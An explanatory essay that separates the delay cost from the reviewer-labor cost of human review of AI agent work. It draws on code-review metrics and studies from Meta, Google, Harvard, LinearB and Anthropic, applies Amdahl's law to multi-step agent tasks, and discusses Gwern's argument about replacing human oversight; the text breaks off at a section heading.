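# Latency cost and labor cost of human review in AI agent workflows

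## Delay and reviewer hours as two costs of one review

Companies now use AI agents for work such as fixing software bugs, answering refund requests and updating customer records. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task of many steps by using tools such as a code editor, a browser or a database. Agents make mistakes, so a person often checks what an agent has done or proposes to do, and then approves it, rejects it or asks for changes. This human review has two costs. The latency cost is the delay that review adds before the work is finished. The labor cost is the hours the reviewer spends, which could have gone to other work.

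Sometimes the person reviews a single action in the middle of a task. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, propose software that pauses at checkpoints, shows a person the proposed action, records the decision and then continues. In three test scenarios, their prototype reached between 1.3 and 9.3 checkpoints per run on average. Because a script approved all of them to let the runs finish unattended, the counts measure how often a person would have had to step in, but not how long the person would have taken to answer or how much work answering would have been.

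The richer measurements come from the review of finished work, above all of code.

### One change, from request to approval

Suppose a developer assigns a bug at 9:00 to an agent such as Copilot, from the code-hosting company GitHub. According to GitHub, Copilot plans the work, opens a pull request (a proposed change that stays out of the shared code base until someone merges it), writes the code, runs the tests and asks for a review. The agent asks for a review at 10:00, but the reviewers are busy with other work until 13:00. One of them then reads the change, tries it out, and approves and merges it at 13:30.

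Review delayed this change by three and a half hours, which is the elapsed review time from the request to the final decision. It consisted of three hours of waiting time, when nobody was looking at the change, followed by half an hour of active review time, when a reviewer was examining it. Only the active review time counts as labor, but all three and a half hours count as delay because the change cannot take effect until the reviewer finishes.

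A request for changes increases both the delay and the reviewer's labor. Suppose the reviewer finds a fault at 13:30 and the agent has a new version ready at 13:45, but the reviewer has moved on to other work and doesn't return until 15:45, when the second check takes ten minutes. The elapsed review time, counted from 10:00, is now five hours and 55 minutes, and the labor has grown from 30 minutes to 40.

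Researchers can measure the delay fairly easily from company records. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026 and divided each pull request into phases. "Pickup" runs from the opening of the pull request to the first response by a human other than the author. "Review lead" runs from that response to the merge or closing. They excluded automated reviewers because a bot that comments within seconds would have ended pickup almost immediately and shifted the wait for a human into review lead. Pickup is almost entirely waiting time, while review lead includes both waiting and labor. A reviewer who leaves one comment at 11:00 and returns at 16:00 adds five hours to review lead but does perhaps ten minutes of work.

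Reviewer labor needs to be measured separately from delay, and Meta and Google have each built a measure of it. Meta (2022) tracks "Time In Review", the time a change spends waiting on reviewers across all its rounds, and "Eyeball Time", the total time reviewers spend looking at it. Meta wanted to reduce Time In Review and kept Eyeball Time as a safeguard, because reviewers could also speed things up by approving changes without reading them, which would lower Eyeball Time. At Google, Jaspan and Green (2024) estimate "active reviewing time" from engineers' tool logs. They sort each engineer's logged actions by time, group them by task, and split the stream into sessions at gaps of ten minutes or more.

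Other studies use one measure as a proxy for the other. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) uses the time until a merge, along with the number of comments, as a proxy for reviewers' workload. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) reports that pull requests from OpenAI's Codex agent "cut review time by 10 times", measuring review time from a pull request's creation to its closing. Reviewers could have produced that drop by responding sooner and reading just as long, or by barely reading at all, and the study does not establish whether these pull requests received real scrutiny. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) separates effort from latency more carefully. It measures effort by the number of reviews and comments and latency by the time to merge, because the size of a change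 correlates much more strongly with effort than with latency.

It is also unclear who counts as a reviewer. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the only human in the discussion was the pull request's own author for 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, against 21.5% of human-written ones. The person who assigned the task is an independent checker if the agent is considered the author, but is checking their own work if the agent is considered a tool. Either way, the check takes that person's time and counts as human review, so the distinction doesn't affect the costs. Requiring an independent reviewer does. While Copilot's agent was in public preview, GitHub's *Reviewing a pull request created by Copilot* told developers that, in projects with required approvals, they could not approve a pull request they had assigned to Copilot. The change had to wait for a second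 person's approval, even if the developer had already read it.

### How to price the two costs

The latency cost is the length of the delay times what an hour of delay costs:

latency cost = hours of delay × value lost per hour

The labor cost is the time reviewers spend times what their time is worth:

labor cost = reviewer hours × price per hour

The value lost per hour depends on what the work is for. Delaying a repair to a broken checkout page loses sales every hour. Delaying a tidier version of an internal report may lose nothing for weeks, then a great deal on the day of the board meeting. If no person or process needs the result sooner, the value lost per hour is zero, and so is the latency cost, however long the wait.

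The labor cost, by contrast, can't be avoided, because any real review takes some of somebody's time. Even when a reviewer draws a fixed salary, an hour of review has a labor cost because the reviewer would otherwise have spent it on something else. The Apache Software Foundation's *ASF Glossary* describes a custom that comes closest to an exception. Under "lazy consensus", a developer on one of the foundation's volunteer-run projects announces a change and goes ahead if nobody objects within, say, three days. This can delay the change by three days without using any reviewer hours, but if nobody looked at the change, no human review took place.

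Either cost can be large while the other is tiny. Suppose an agent asks at 17:00 for permission to install a repair, and the person in charge sees the request at 9:00 the next morning and approves it in two seconds. At $100 an hour, the labor costs less than six cents. If the fault costs the company $50 an hour, the 16-hour delay costs $800. Suppose instead that an auditor spends four hours on an agent's analysis that nobody needs until next month. At the same rate, the labor costs $400 and the delay costs nothing.

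Delay and reviewer hours also add up differently. If a company asks two people to approve each change, it pays for two reviews. The delay need not double, since both people can review at the same time and the change waits only for the slower one.

A single figure for "human time" hides the difference between delay and reviewer hours. Mathews (2026), in *Amdahl's law for AI agents*, borrows a rule from parallel computing: if a fraction H of a workflow depends on people, better agents can speed the workflow up by a factor of at most 1/H. H includes all the time the system is blocked on a person. If a ten-hour workflow is blocked for four hours, H is 40% and the maximum speedup is 2.5 times. That maximum is the same whether the reviewer worked all four hours, at a cost of $400, or worked for five minutes, at a cost of about $8, and spent the rest in meetings. The rule is correct about speed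 in both cases, but a company can't use it to decide whether to hire another reviewer or get the current one to answer sooner.

In Mathews's illustration, an agent researches a topic for two hours and a person reviews the result for 30 minutes, so the review takes a fifth of the total time. If a faster agent does the research in 30 seconds, the same review takes 98% of the total time. The labor cost of the review is $50 in both cases.

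The two costs also tend to fall on different people. *Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging* (2022) cites a Microsoft study of the difficulties of code review in which slow response was the top concern, raised by the developers who had submitted the changes. Mathews quotes a complaint from the reviewing side by the programmer Armin Ronacher, who starts parallel agents less often than he used to because "it's only so much my mind can review".

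### Asynchronous agents and after-the-fact review

People who want to shorten the wait often reach for one of two arrangements and talk about them as if they were the same.

In asynchronous work, agents and people do other tasks while a review is pending. GitHub calls Copilot's coding agent asynchronous in this sense. GitHub's *Ask Copilot coding agent to make changes in any pull request* (2025) describes a feature in which a developer asks for a change to an existing pull request, and the agent works in the background and then requests a review. The developer can do something else in the meantime, but the change is still delayed because the original pull request stays as it was until the developer merges the agent's version.

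After-the-fact review lets a change take effect at once and has a person check it later, whereas blocking review must end before the change takes effect. Programmers made this distinction long before coding agents existed. The documentation for Review Board, a code review tool, uses the terms pre-commit and post-commit review. The Apache glossary uses "Review-Then-Commit" and "Commit-Then-Review". Under Commit-Then-Review, developers may make changes at will, but a colleague's later veto forces a reversal. According to the glossary, this suits rapid prototyping but may let more bugs through.

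The change from the invented company, with its request at 10:00 and its reviewer at 13:00, comes out like this:

| Arrangement | Change takes effect | Agent, 10:00 to 13:30 | Reviewer's labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking review, agent waits | 13:30 | idle | 30 minutes |
| Blocking review, asynchronous work | 13:30 | on other tasks | 30 minutes |
| After-the-fact review | 10:00 | on other tasks | 30 minutes |

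Asynchronous work saves the agent's time but doesn't get the change out any sooner. Reviewing the change after release gets it out three and a half hours earlier, but any fault is live for that time. Neither approach reduces the reviewer hours in the last column. A company can reduce those only if people read less, read faster or leave some changes unread.

### A team of four reviewers

The later calculations use this change as an example, with more figures added. The team and all its figures are invented.

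Four reviewers each spend three hours of an eight-hour day on review, for a total of 12 reviewer hours a day. Each review takes half an hour of active time, so the team can finish 24 reviews a day. An agent takes one hour to write a change, and an average of 21.6 changes arrive each day. Reviewing them takes 10.8 reviewer hours, so utilization (the share of available reviewer time that incoming reviews take up) is 90%. Because utilization is high, each change waits three hours before a reviewer opens it. Reviewer time costs $100 an hour, and every change passes its first review.

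The labor cost is then $50 per change and $1,080 per day. The elapsed review time is three and a half hours per change, so a result that the agent could have delivered after one hour arrives after four and a half. The cost of that delay depends on the value lost per hour, which is deliberately left unspecified in this example. At about $14 an hour, the delay costs as much as the reviewer, and at $100 an hour it costs seven times as much.

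The three-hour wait is realistic, since Meta found in early 2021 that its median change spent a few hours in review. Three hours of review a day is high, since *The End of Code Review* (2026) gives 10–15% of working hours for developers at large organizations, or roughly an hour a day. The example assumes that the four reviewers already receive a good deal of agent-written work. This is plausible because the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled at the company that He and colleagues studied. Three agents could keep the reviewers this busy, since 21.6 changes take 21.6 agent hours and three agents work 24 hours in an eight-hour day.

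*The End of Code Review* argues that agents should replace human inspection, partly because human review takes up reviewers' working hours and delays teams that want to release software continuously. The delay is easy to notice when a human author is waiting for an answer. An agent can start its next task as soon as it requests a review, and dozens of agents can do so at once. Does the delay still matter then, or only the reviewers' hours? And when an organization gives up human review, which of the two costs is the reason?

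## Waiting for a reviewer and the review itself

A review goes through several stages between the request and when the agent can continue, and only some of them use a reviewer's time. The table divides the five hours and 55 minutes of review into stages for the invented change, in the version where the reviewer finds a fault. The split of the reviewer's first half hour is also invented.

| Stage | Clock time | Delay | Reviewer's labor |
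|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | 10:00 | seconds | none |
| Waiting for someone to pick it up | 10:00 to 13:00 | 180 minutes | none |
| Recovering the context | 13:00 to 13:05 | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Reading and testing | 13:05 to 13:28 | 23 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Decision to ask for changes | 13:28 to 13:30 | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Agent revises the change | 13:30 to 13:45 | 15 minutes | none |
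| Waiting for the reviewer to return | 13:45 to 15:45 | 120 minutes | none |
| Second check and approval | 15:45 to 15:55 | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Agent resumes | from 15:55 | seconds or minutes | none |

The reviewer works for 40 of the 355 minutes. The change spends 300 minutes waiting for the reviewer and 15 with the agent.

Notification takes seconds, but the notice can go to the wrong person. Meta's software for recommending reviewers used to include the person who did the review in its top three suggestions less than 60% of the time. A new model raised that to nearly 75%. The number of changes reviewed within 24 hours rose by only 1.5%, which suggests most of the wait had other causes.

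Waiting for a reviewer to pick up the change adds only delay. Recovering the context afterward adds labor too, because the reviewer has to remember what the task was and how this part of the code works before judging the change. A long wait can increase that labor, since a reviewer who comes back after two hours may need a minute, while one who comes back after two weeks may have to start again. Meta noticed the same effect on authors, who have to switch between tasks when reviews are slow. Switching doesn't tire an agent, but the person who gave it the task still has to recall what they wanted.

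Reading and testing also add both latency and labor, though not always in equal amounts. If the reviewer answers email while the tests run for 20 minutes, the tests add 20 minutes of latency but no review labor. The decision is usually short, but it can add a long delay if the reviewer lacks the authority to approve or wants a second opinion from someone who is unavailable.

Each round of changes repeats the earlier stages, though agents speed up the revision. A human author might take until the next morning to revise the change, while the agent in the example took 15 minutes. Most of the round is then spent waiting for the reviewer to return.

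When the approval arrives, the agent has to reload its record of the task, and other people may have changed the same code in the meantime. Resuming takes reviewer time only if somebody has to restart the agent or resolve a conflict.

### What the usual metrics record

"Time in review" and "time to merge" are differences between two timestamps, so they measure delay. In the example, treating them as hours worked would be wrong by a factor of almost nine.

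The names of these metrics make it easy to mistake elapsed time for the time a reviewer spends working. LinearB, a company that sells tools for measuring and speeding up code review, divides the time a code change takes into coding time, pickup time, review time and deploy time. In *Code generation is faster than ever, but shipping value isn't*, a post on LinearB's blog, Pearson defines review time as "how long the review itself takes". If a tool calculates that figure from timestamps, it will also include time when the reviewer was away, as "review lead" does.

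Another weakness of time to merge is that a change can merge without any review. In the public GitHub projects covered by *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, the median time to merge was lower for agent-written pull requests than for human-written ones in every month of the study, but people also reviewed a smaller share of the agent-written ones. A developer who merges an agent's change unread after one minute lowers the median without making reviews any faster.

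He and colleagues leave bots out of their measure of the first response, but Jellyfish, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, includes them in the "time to first review" it published in an account of its own team's use of an AI reviewer. Jellyfish also reports there that cycle time rose, which it attributes to twice as many pull requests competing for people's attention.

Researchers mostly estimate review labor by counting comments, reviews, and participants. These counts are rough measures, since a reviewer can read for 40 minutes and approve without commenting, or leave five comments that only say "typo". Bots also now write many of the comments. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of 2,590 developers, 93% had seen an AI review bot comment on pull requests they were reviewing. Nobody spends time writing a bot's comment,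 but it still takes up reviewers' time, since 89% of the developers who answered a question about such comments said they check whether the comments are valid.

Proxies for labor can also change when proxies for delay barely do. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) compares agent-written with human-written pull requests using Cliff's delta, which ranges from −1 to 1. It is the chance that a randomly chosen agent pull request has the higher value, minus the chance that a randomly chosen human one does. For Devin, a coding agent from the company Cognition, the delta is −0.087 for time to merge (negligible) and 0.365 for the number of comments (a medium effect). Devin's pull requests drew noticeably more comments but merged about as fast, so using time to merge as a measure of effort would have missed the difference.

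Trends in review comments also depend on whether comments are counted per line or per change. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell by roughly half between early 2024 and mid-2026, and interprets this as a sign of reduced attention. That may be right, but if changes double in length and get a third more comments each, comments per line fall by a third even though comments per change rise. Neither figure measures how long anyone spent reading.

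### Timing the reviewer

The alternative is to measure active time, as Jaspan and Green do at Google with tool logs and Meta does with Eyeball Time. Both methods depend on the reviewer doing something that the software can record. Google's ten-minute cutoff can count a nine-minute phone call as review if the change is open, and can miss fifteen minutes that a reviewer spends thinking without touching the keyboard. Neither method records conversations at a desk or time spent away from the computer working out whether a design is sound.

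Asking people to log their hours would catch the walk, but the logs would depend on people's sense of time. A trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives some reason to distrust that sense. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes the trial's design. In spring 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks from their own lists, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI tools on each task. Afterwards the developers believed that the tools had made them 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer with the tools.

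METR also recorded the developers' screens, which gives a direct measure of active time. Jerz (2025), in *Study finds AI tools made open source software developers 19 percent slower*, quotes a press account saying that, on tasks where developers could use AI, they spent 9% of their time reviewing and correcting its code. The recordings also showed stretches with no screen activity, when the developers could have been thinking or taking a break.

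The 9% figure comes from developers who checked the output of the AI tools they were using as they worked. They had no colleague to wait for, so the delay was about as long as the review itself. The tools also dated from early 2025. The figure can't be applied to an agent that finishes a whole change alone and hands it to somebody else.

### Reviewers at Google before coding agents

*Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) gives a baseline from before agents, based on interviews, a survey and the logs of nine million reviewed changes at Google. The median review took less than four hours from beginning to end. Developers spent an average of 3.2 hours a week reviewing (median 2.6). That average is about 8% of a 40-hour week, a little below the share that *The End of Code Review* gives.

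The median developer at Google reviewed four changes a week. Dividing the median 2.6 hours of weekly review time by four gives about 39 minutes per change, or roughly a sixth of a four-hour review. This estimate is crude because the developer with the median hours may not be the one with the median number of changes, and some changes had more than one reviewer. Still, it is close to the one-seventh share of active time in the invented team's reviews.

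Google was also quick. It built its own review tool and expects fast answers. At a company where the median review takes a day, the same 39 minutes would be under 3% of the elapsed time.

### Elapsed time after companies adopted agents

Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard University measured how review changed after companies adopted coding agents. Jellyfish supplied the data, which UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* puts at 300 million work events, such as commits (saved changes to code) and pull requests, at more than 700 software companies with over 700,000 employees, from 2021 to March 2026. According to TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard*, the study uses a difference-in-differences analysis. It compares how a company's figures change after adoption with how they change over the same period at companies that adopt at other times. This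 removes the effect of anything that slows reviews everywhere at once, such as a holiday season.

Their main results for review are these:

| Measure | Change after agents arrived | What it tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | up 23% | demand for review |
| Average time from submission to merge | up 49%, from 7.03 to 10.48 days | delay |
| Comments per pull request | up 35% | labor, roughly |
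| Share of pull requests where reviewers required changes | nearly doubled | delay and labor |
| Share of employees who take part in review | up 14% | labor, roughly |

The summary at the top of TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* mistakenly applies the 49% figure to comments. The article's text correctly applies it to the time taken to review and merge, since 10.48 days is 49% more than 7.03, and puts comments at 35%. UA.News and TecnoAndroid agree with the text. TechRadar also describes the 10.48 days as the length of the average review process, but the span runs from submission to merge. It therefore includes every stage in the first table except the agent's resumption, as well as any time an approved change sits unmerged.

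The 35% rise in comments per pull request is weaker evidence of added human labor than it looks, because AI agents wrote 23.3% of all review comments. If the 35% includes those comments and agents wrote none before adoption, people's comments per pull request rose by only about 3.5% (1.35 × 0.767 ≈ 1.035). The real increase could be anywhere between 3.5% and 35%.

Chen and Stratton found no significant change in total employment, so a 14% larger share of employees reviewing means about 14% more reviewers. Pull requests rose by 23%, so each reviewer had about 8% more of them. Total reviewer hours almost certainly went up unless people read each change much faster. The size of the increase is unknown because the data record events rather than time spent.

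An average of 10.48 days can also mislead, since a few neglected changes can produce most of it. If nine of ten pull requests merge after half a day and the tenth after 65 days, the average is about 7 days. If the tenth takes 100 days instead, the average rises to about 10.5 days, although the other nine merge as quickly as before and the median is still half a day.

Medians from other sources don't show whether ordinary changes slowed down. In a study with OpenAI, Jellyfish found that the median cycle time was 16.7 hours at companies with no AI use and 12.7 hours at companies whose engineers used AI on every coding day. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) cites the analytics vendor Faros AI, which studied organizations with 22,000 developers in total and compared their periods of lowest and highest AI adoption. The median time in review rose by 441.5%, to more than five times its earlier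 level. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, reports from the same data that the time to first review and the average review time about doubled. The median could have risen more than the average if quick reviews slowed the most, say from one hour to five, while reviews that used to take a week now take two.

The findings may conflict partly because of what cycle time includes. LinearB's definition includes writing the code, and if Jellyfish's does too, faster writing could hide slower review. Chen and Stratton's design deserves the most weight of the three, because the two vendors compare companies or periods that differ in more than their use of AI. When Jellyfish presented a preliminary version of the Harvard paper, covering 500 companies, it wrote that pull requests were moving faster and cycle times were "compressing". The later results, which separate agents from older code-completion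 assistants, show the opposite.

### The wait for pickup in LinearB's benchmark

LinearB's 2026 benchmark measures how long pull requests wait for a reviewer. Pearson reports that agent-written pull requests wait 5.3 times longer, based on a sample of more than 8 million pull requests. The Finnish technology outlet ETN also reports a wait over five times longer, but says that year's benchmark covered 2.7 million pull requests by 83,000 developers at 253 organizations. The difference in sample size is unexplained. LinearB profits if companies believe that review is their bottleneck, and Pearson's post ends by offering a demonstration of its product.

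Pearson's post also leaves out the actual waiting times, which are needed to interpret the ratio. If other changes wait half an hour, agent-written ones wait about two hours and 40 minutes, which few teams would mind. If other changes wait a day, agent-written ones wait more than five days.

Some of the wait may come from the size of the changes. LinearB found that AI-assisted pull requests were 2.6 times larger than those written without AI, and reviewers tend to put off long changes. The wait itself takes none of the reviewer's time, but a larger change takes longer to read, though probably less than 2.6 times as long because people skim. ETN gives another explanation for the wait, which is that an agent's change often has no clear owner who will chase a reviewer.

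Many agent-written changes are never merged. At the best-performing organizations, 79% of them merged within 30 days, compared with 92% of human-written changes. At the weaker organizations, only 37% of agent-written changes did. A time to merge that counts only merged changes can look healthy while a fifth or more of the agents' work sits untouched or is closed without merging.

The long waits in LinearB's data and the short merge times on public GitHub may both be accurate. Many agent-written pull requests on public GitHub have no second person to wait for, whereas LinearB's customers are companies, where a colleague usually has to approve.

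### How much of the delay is waiting

For work that goes to a colleague, most of the delay is waiting, probably by a wide margin. Chen and Stratton's average rose by 3.45 days. Even if those are eight-hour working days, reviewers would have had to spend about 27 more hours reading the average change for active time to explain the rise. With only 14% more reviewers and 23% more pull requests, the workforce cannot have done nearly that much extra reading.

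The data are much less clear about which kind of waiting grew. A change can sit unread for longer before anyone opens it, or it can go back and forth more often. The near doubling in the share of changes that reviewers sent back suggests that rounds matter. Every round includes a revision and another wait for the reviewer, neither of which takes reviewer time. He et al. measured the wait for a first review separately from what follows, and found that AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge. That period, however, also combines time spent reading with time spent waiting.

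Calendar time also includes hours when nobody is working. If a developer asks for a review at 17:00 on Friday and gets it at 9:00 on Monday, the elapsed time is 64 hours, almost all of it outside working hours. Hiring more reviewers might not shorten that wait if none of them worked weekends.

Waiting accounts for a smaller share of the delay when the reviewer is already there, as in METR's trial, or when the work takes days to check. If an auditor starts reading an agent's 300-page analysis immediately and finishes three days later, the whole delay is reading time. The missing figure for ordinary agent-written pull requests is how many minutes the reviewer spends, which Google and Meta have the tools to record.

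## When one agent must wait at every step

A three-hour wait for one approval is tolerable for most work. But some tasks need several approvals in a row, and each one holds up everything after it. Suppose a company asks an agent to move its customer records to a new database. The agent designs the new tables, writes a program to copy the records, copies a trial batch, changes the company's application to read from the new tables, and finally deletes the old ones. If the reviewer rejects the table design, the copying program is useless, so the agent shouldn't write it until someone has approved the design. Each later step must likewise wait for approval of the one before it.

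With the hypothetical team's figures, each of the five steps takes four and a half hours: one hour of agent work, three hours of waiting and half an hour of active review. The whole task takes 22.5 hours, or nearly three eight-hour working days. Without review, the agent would finish in five hours.

The case for removing review because of delay is strongest for a task like this. The agent can do unrelated work while it waits, but that doesn't finish the new database any sooner. If the reviewer sends back every step once, with the same timings as in the earlier example, the task takes about 12 hours longer, of which only 50 minutes are labor. Because reviewers go home, an agent that starts at 17:00 finishes one step that evening instead of all five.

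Longer tasks also tend to need more approvals. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) shows why with a simple model. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time gets 100 steps in a row right only 36.6% of the time, so a person has to check the work at intervals. To keep the chance of an error-free stretch at 80% or more, the agent can take at most log(0.8)/log(0.99), or about 22, steps between checks. At 95% reliability per step, it can take only four. The number of checks, and so the number of waits, grows in proportion to the length of the task.

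Under Liang's formula, raising an agent's reliability from 99% to 99.9% lengthens the interval between checks from 22 steps to 223, so an agent that makes a tenth as many errors needs about a tenth as many checks. That is a much faster fall than the logarithmic one Liang describes. Better agents could therefore need far fewer approvals, unless companies respond by giving them much longer tasks.

### Amdahl's law and the five-step task

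Mathews's limit on the speedup from better agents goes back to 1967, when the computer scientist Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors speeds up only the part of a program that can run in parallel. The same reasoning applies to any job in which one part gets faster and the rest doesn't.

Suppose a job takes time T, and a fraction p of that time goes to the part that will get faster. If that part becomes s times faster, it takes pT/s instead of pT. The rest of the job still takes (1 − p)T. The new total is therefore

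new time = (1 − p)T + pT/s

Dividing the old time by the new time gives the speedup:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

As s grows, p/s shrinks toward zero, and the speedup approaches 1/(1 − p) but never exceeds it. When people account for all of the time that agents can't speed up, 1 − p is the fraction Mathews calls H.

In the database task, the agent works for 5 of the 22.5 hours, so p is 0.222. If the agent becomes ten times faster, the speedup is 1/(0.778 + 0.022), or 1.25, and the task takes 18 hours. Even if the agent worked instantly, the speedup would be only 1.29, because 17.5 hours of waiting and review would remain.

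| Case | Agent work | Waiting | Active review | Total | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5 h | 15 h | 2.5 h | 22.5 h | 1 |
| Agent ten times faster | 0.5 h | 15 h | 2.5 h | 18 h | 1.25 |
| No waiting | 5 h | none | 2.5 h | 7.5 h | 3 |
| No waiting, agent ten times faster | 0.5 h | none | 2.5 h | 3 h | 7.5 |
| No review | 5 h | none | none | 5 h | 4.5 |
| No review, agent ten times faster | 0.5 h | none | none | 0.5 h | 45 |

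The reviewer works for 2.5 hours in each of the first four cases, at a cost of $250. Making the agent ten times faster saves 4.5 hours, while a reviewer who always answered at once would save 15 hours without skipping any checks. Dropping review as well would save only another 2.5 hours, so for this company the delay is mostly a reason to shorten the waits rather than to remove the reviewer.

If the company has both a fast agent and an attentive reviewer, the task takes 3 hours, 2.5 of which are review. Dropping review then makes the task six times faster. With the slower agent, dropping review makes it only 1.5 times faster (5 hours instead of 7.5). Measured by this speedup, the case for removing review gets stronger as agents improve.

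But the saving is 2.5 hours in both cases. If each hour of delay costs the company $100, dropping review saves $250 whether the agent is slow or fast. The ratio matters only if the company has more tasks waiting. If it can start each task as soon as the last one ends, dropping review lets the fast agent complete six times as many, and the extra output could be worth far more than $250.

### Gwern's argument about human speed

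The argument is older than today's coding agents. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen responds to a proposal to make powerful AI safe by having it only give information, while people approve and carry out every action. Gwern calls such systems Tool AIs and systems that act on their own Agent AIs. He expects Agent AIs to win out, partly because systems that can act can also learn better, and partly because people slow Tool AIs down.

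Gwern's second reason is based on Amdahl's law. If a person overseeing a high-frequency trading algorithm accounts for half of the time each decision takes, speeding up the algorithm can never make decisions more than twice as fast. As the AI improves, the gain from replacing the person grows. A firm might even replace the person with an AI that is worse in many ways, as long as it is faster or cheaper. Gwern concedes that regulation, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop this, but thinks the pressure to replace people will always exist.

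High-frequency trading is an unusually strong example for the argument. A trading opportunity can vanish in a fraction of a second, so even a person who watches the screen all day and answers at once is too slow. Shortening the review queue can't solve this, because reading and deciding alone take too long. In the database task, by contrast, the 2.5 hours of active review may be well worth spending to avoid losing every customer's records, and the company could reduce the 15 hours of waiting while still checking the work.

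Of Gwern's examples, only trading shows that waiting for a person is itself ruinous. The others involve problems other than delay. The US Air Force struggled to hire and retain enough pilots to oversee its drones, and that labor shortage would persist even if every pilot responded instantly. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, the problem is the quality of human judgment. Gwern argues that from around 2007 the human players lost games by making mistakes that the programs would not have made.

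Gwern also cites Knight Capital, a trading firm whose automated trading went badly wrong, and argues that when a firm keeps few people in the loop, they can have trouble finding the problem before the losses mount. An agent that acts faster also does damage faster when something goes wrong, and the speedup formula leaves this out because it counts only the time to finish.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has applied the same law to its own work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that human code review has become a bottleneck as staff push more code. The typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic cautions that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity. This bottleneck arises because reviewers have more code to read, whereas the agent in the database task would have to wait even if it were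 the only agent in the company.

### Waits in live sessions

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows the five-step problem on a small scale. In its original default setting, it asks the user for approval before each file change or command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that this makes it impossible to start a large task and walk away. (Anthropic has since made an automated check the default on most plans, as Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains.)

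Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people handled those prompts before the change. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

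Many experienced users, then, had stopped approving each action and instead stepped in when something looked wrong. A user who watches the agent work still spends time on oversight, but the agent doesn't have to wait. A user who comes back only at the end saves that time too, but can't catch a mistake midway.

That trend fits the argument from delay but doesn't prove it. Users may have switched because they trusted the agent more, because they were tired of answering prompts, or, as Anthropic suggests, because the default had never suited them. Users who reach 750 sessions also liked the product enough to keep using it.

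Anthropic found a similar pattern among companies that build their own agents on its models. Its classifier detected human involvement in 87% of tool calls (single actions, such as running a command) on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. One of Anthropic's explanations is that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, which fits the arithmetic of the database task. The classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so the true figures are probably lower.

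The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. If a user takes one minute to respond, the user accounts for 57% of the elapsed time, and a faster agent could speed up the exchange by a factor of at most 1.75. A one-minute response adds little to the longest turns. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, before falling somewhat. Within Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 in August 2025 to 3.3 in December.

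None of these figures measures how long people took to respond. Two studies of computing loads come closer to measuring this because they examined what happens in a session while the model is idle. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,265 Claude Code and Codex sessions from the day-to-day work of 43 developers. The agents took an average of 4.3 minutes to complete a request, and waiting for the human took up 92.3% of the sessions' total time. By Amdahl's law, even an infinitely fast agent could have made these sessions only about 1.08 times faster.

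The gaps between requests include typing, lunch and sleep as well as review. When Zhu and colleagues capped each gap at one hour, the human share fell to 64.3%. This implies that roughly 85% of the waiting time came more than an hour into a gap, when the developer had probably gone to do something else. The median session contained only one request, though a tenth contained 18 or more.

In *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied 35,037 coding-agent sessions in commercial use and found that the median session was executing for only 20% of its lifetime. Most idle periods lasted between one and ten minutes, much less than the invented team's three hours, presumably because the user was often at the keyboard. Human approval caused some of the idle time, but Chang and colleagues don't report how much, so 80% is an upper limit on the share of the median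 session's lifetime spent waiting for approval.

Formal approvals may not be the main reason that live sessions stop and start. Anthropic found that Claude Code paused for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and that only 11% of the pauses were to get approval or confirmation. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real users' sessions with coding agents, found far fewer pauses. Claude Code stopped to ask in about 3% of turns, and users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2%. But users pushed back after roughly 46% of prompts, typically by asking for a correction once the agent had finished its turn. The agent can't start on a correction until a person has read the result, so these are dependent steps too, and approving actions automatically won't remove them.

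Some organizations don't mind the delay. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) describes 20 agents in use at companies in detail, and only five of them needed to respond in real time. The other 15 tolerated longer processing, and seven of those involved human review with relaxed timing. Some agents handled requests in hourly or overnight batches. People in the study compared the agent with a colleague who would otherwise have done the work, so an agent that took five minutes still seemed more than ten times faster.

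Someone who tolerates a five-minute response may not tolerate five three-hour waits. Still, it matters how long a colleague would take. If an engineer would have needed two weeks to move the database, the company may be happy to have it done in three days, even though it could have been done in five hours.

### Longer waits elsewhere in the company

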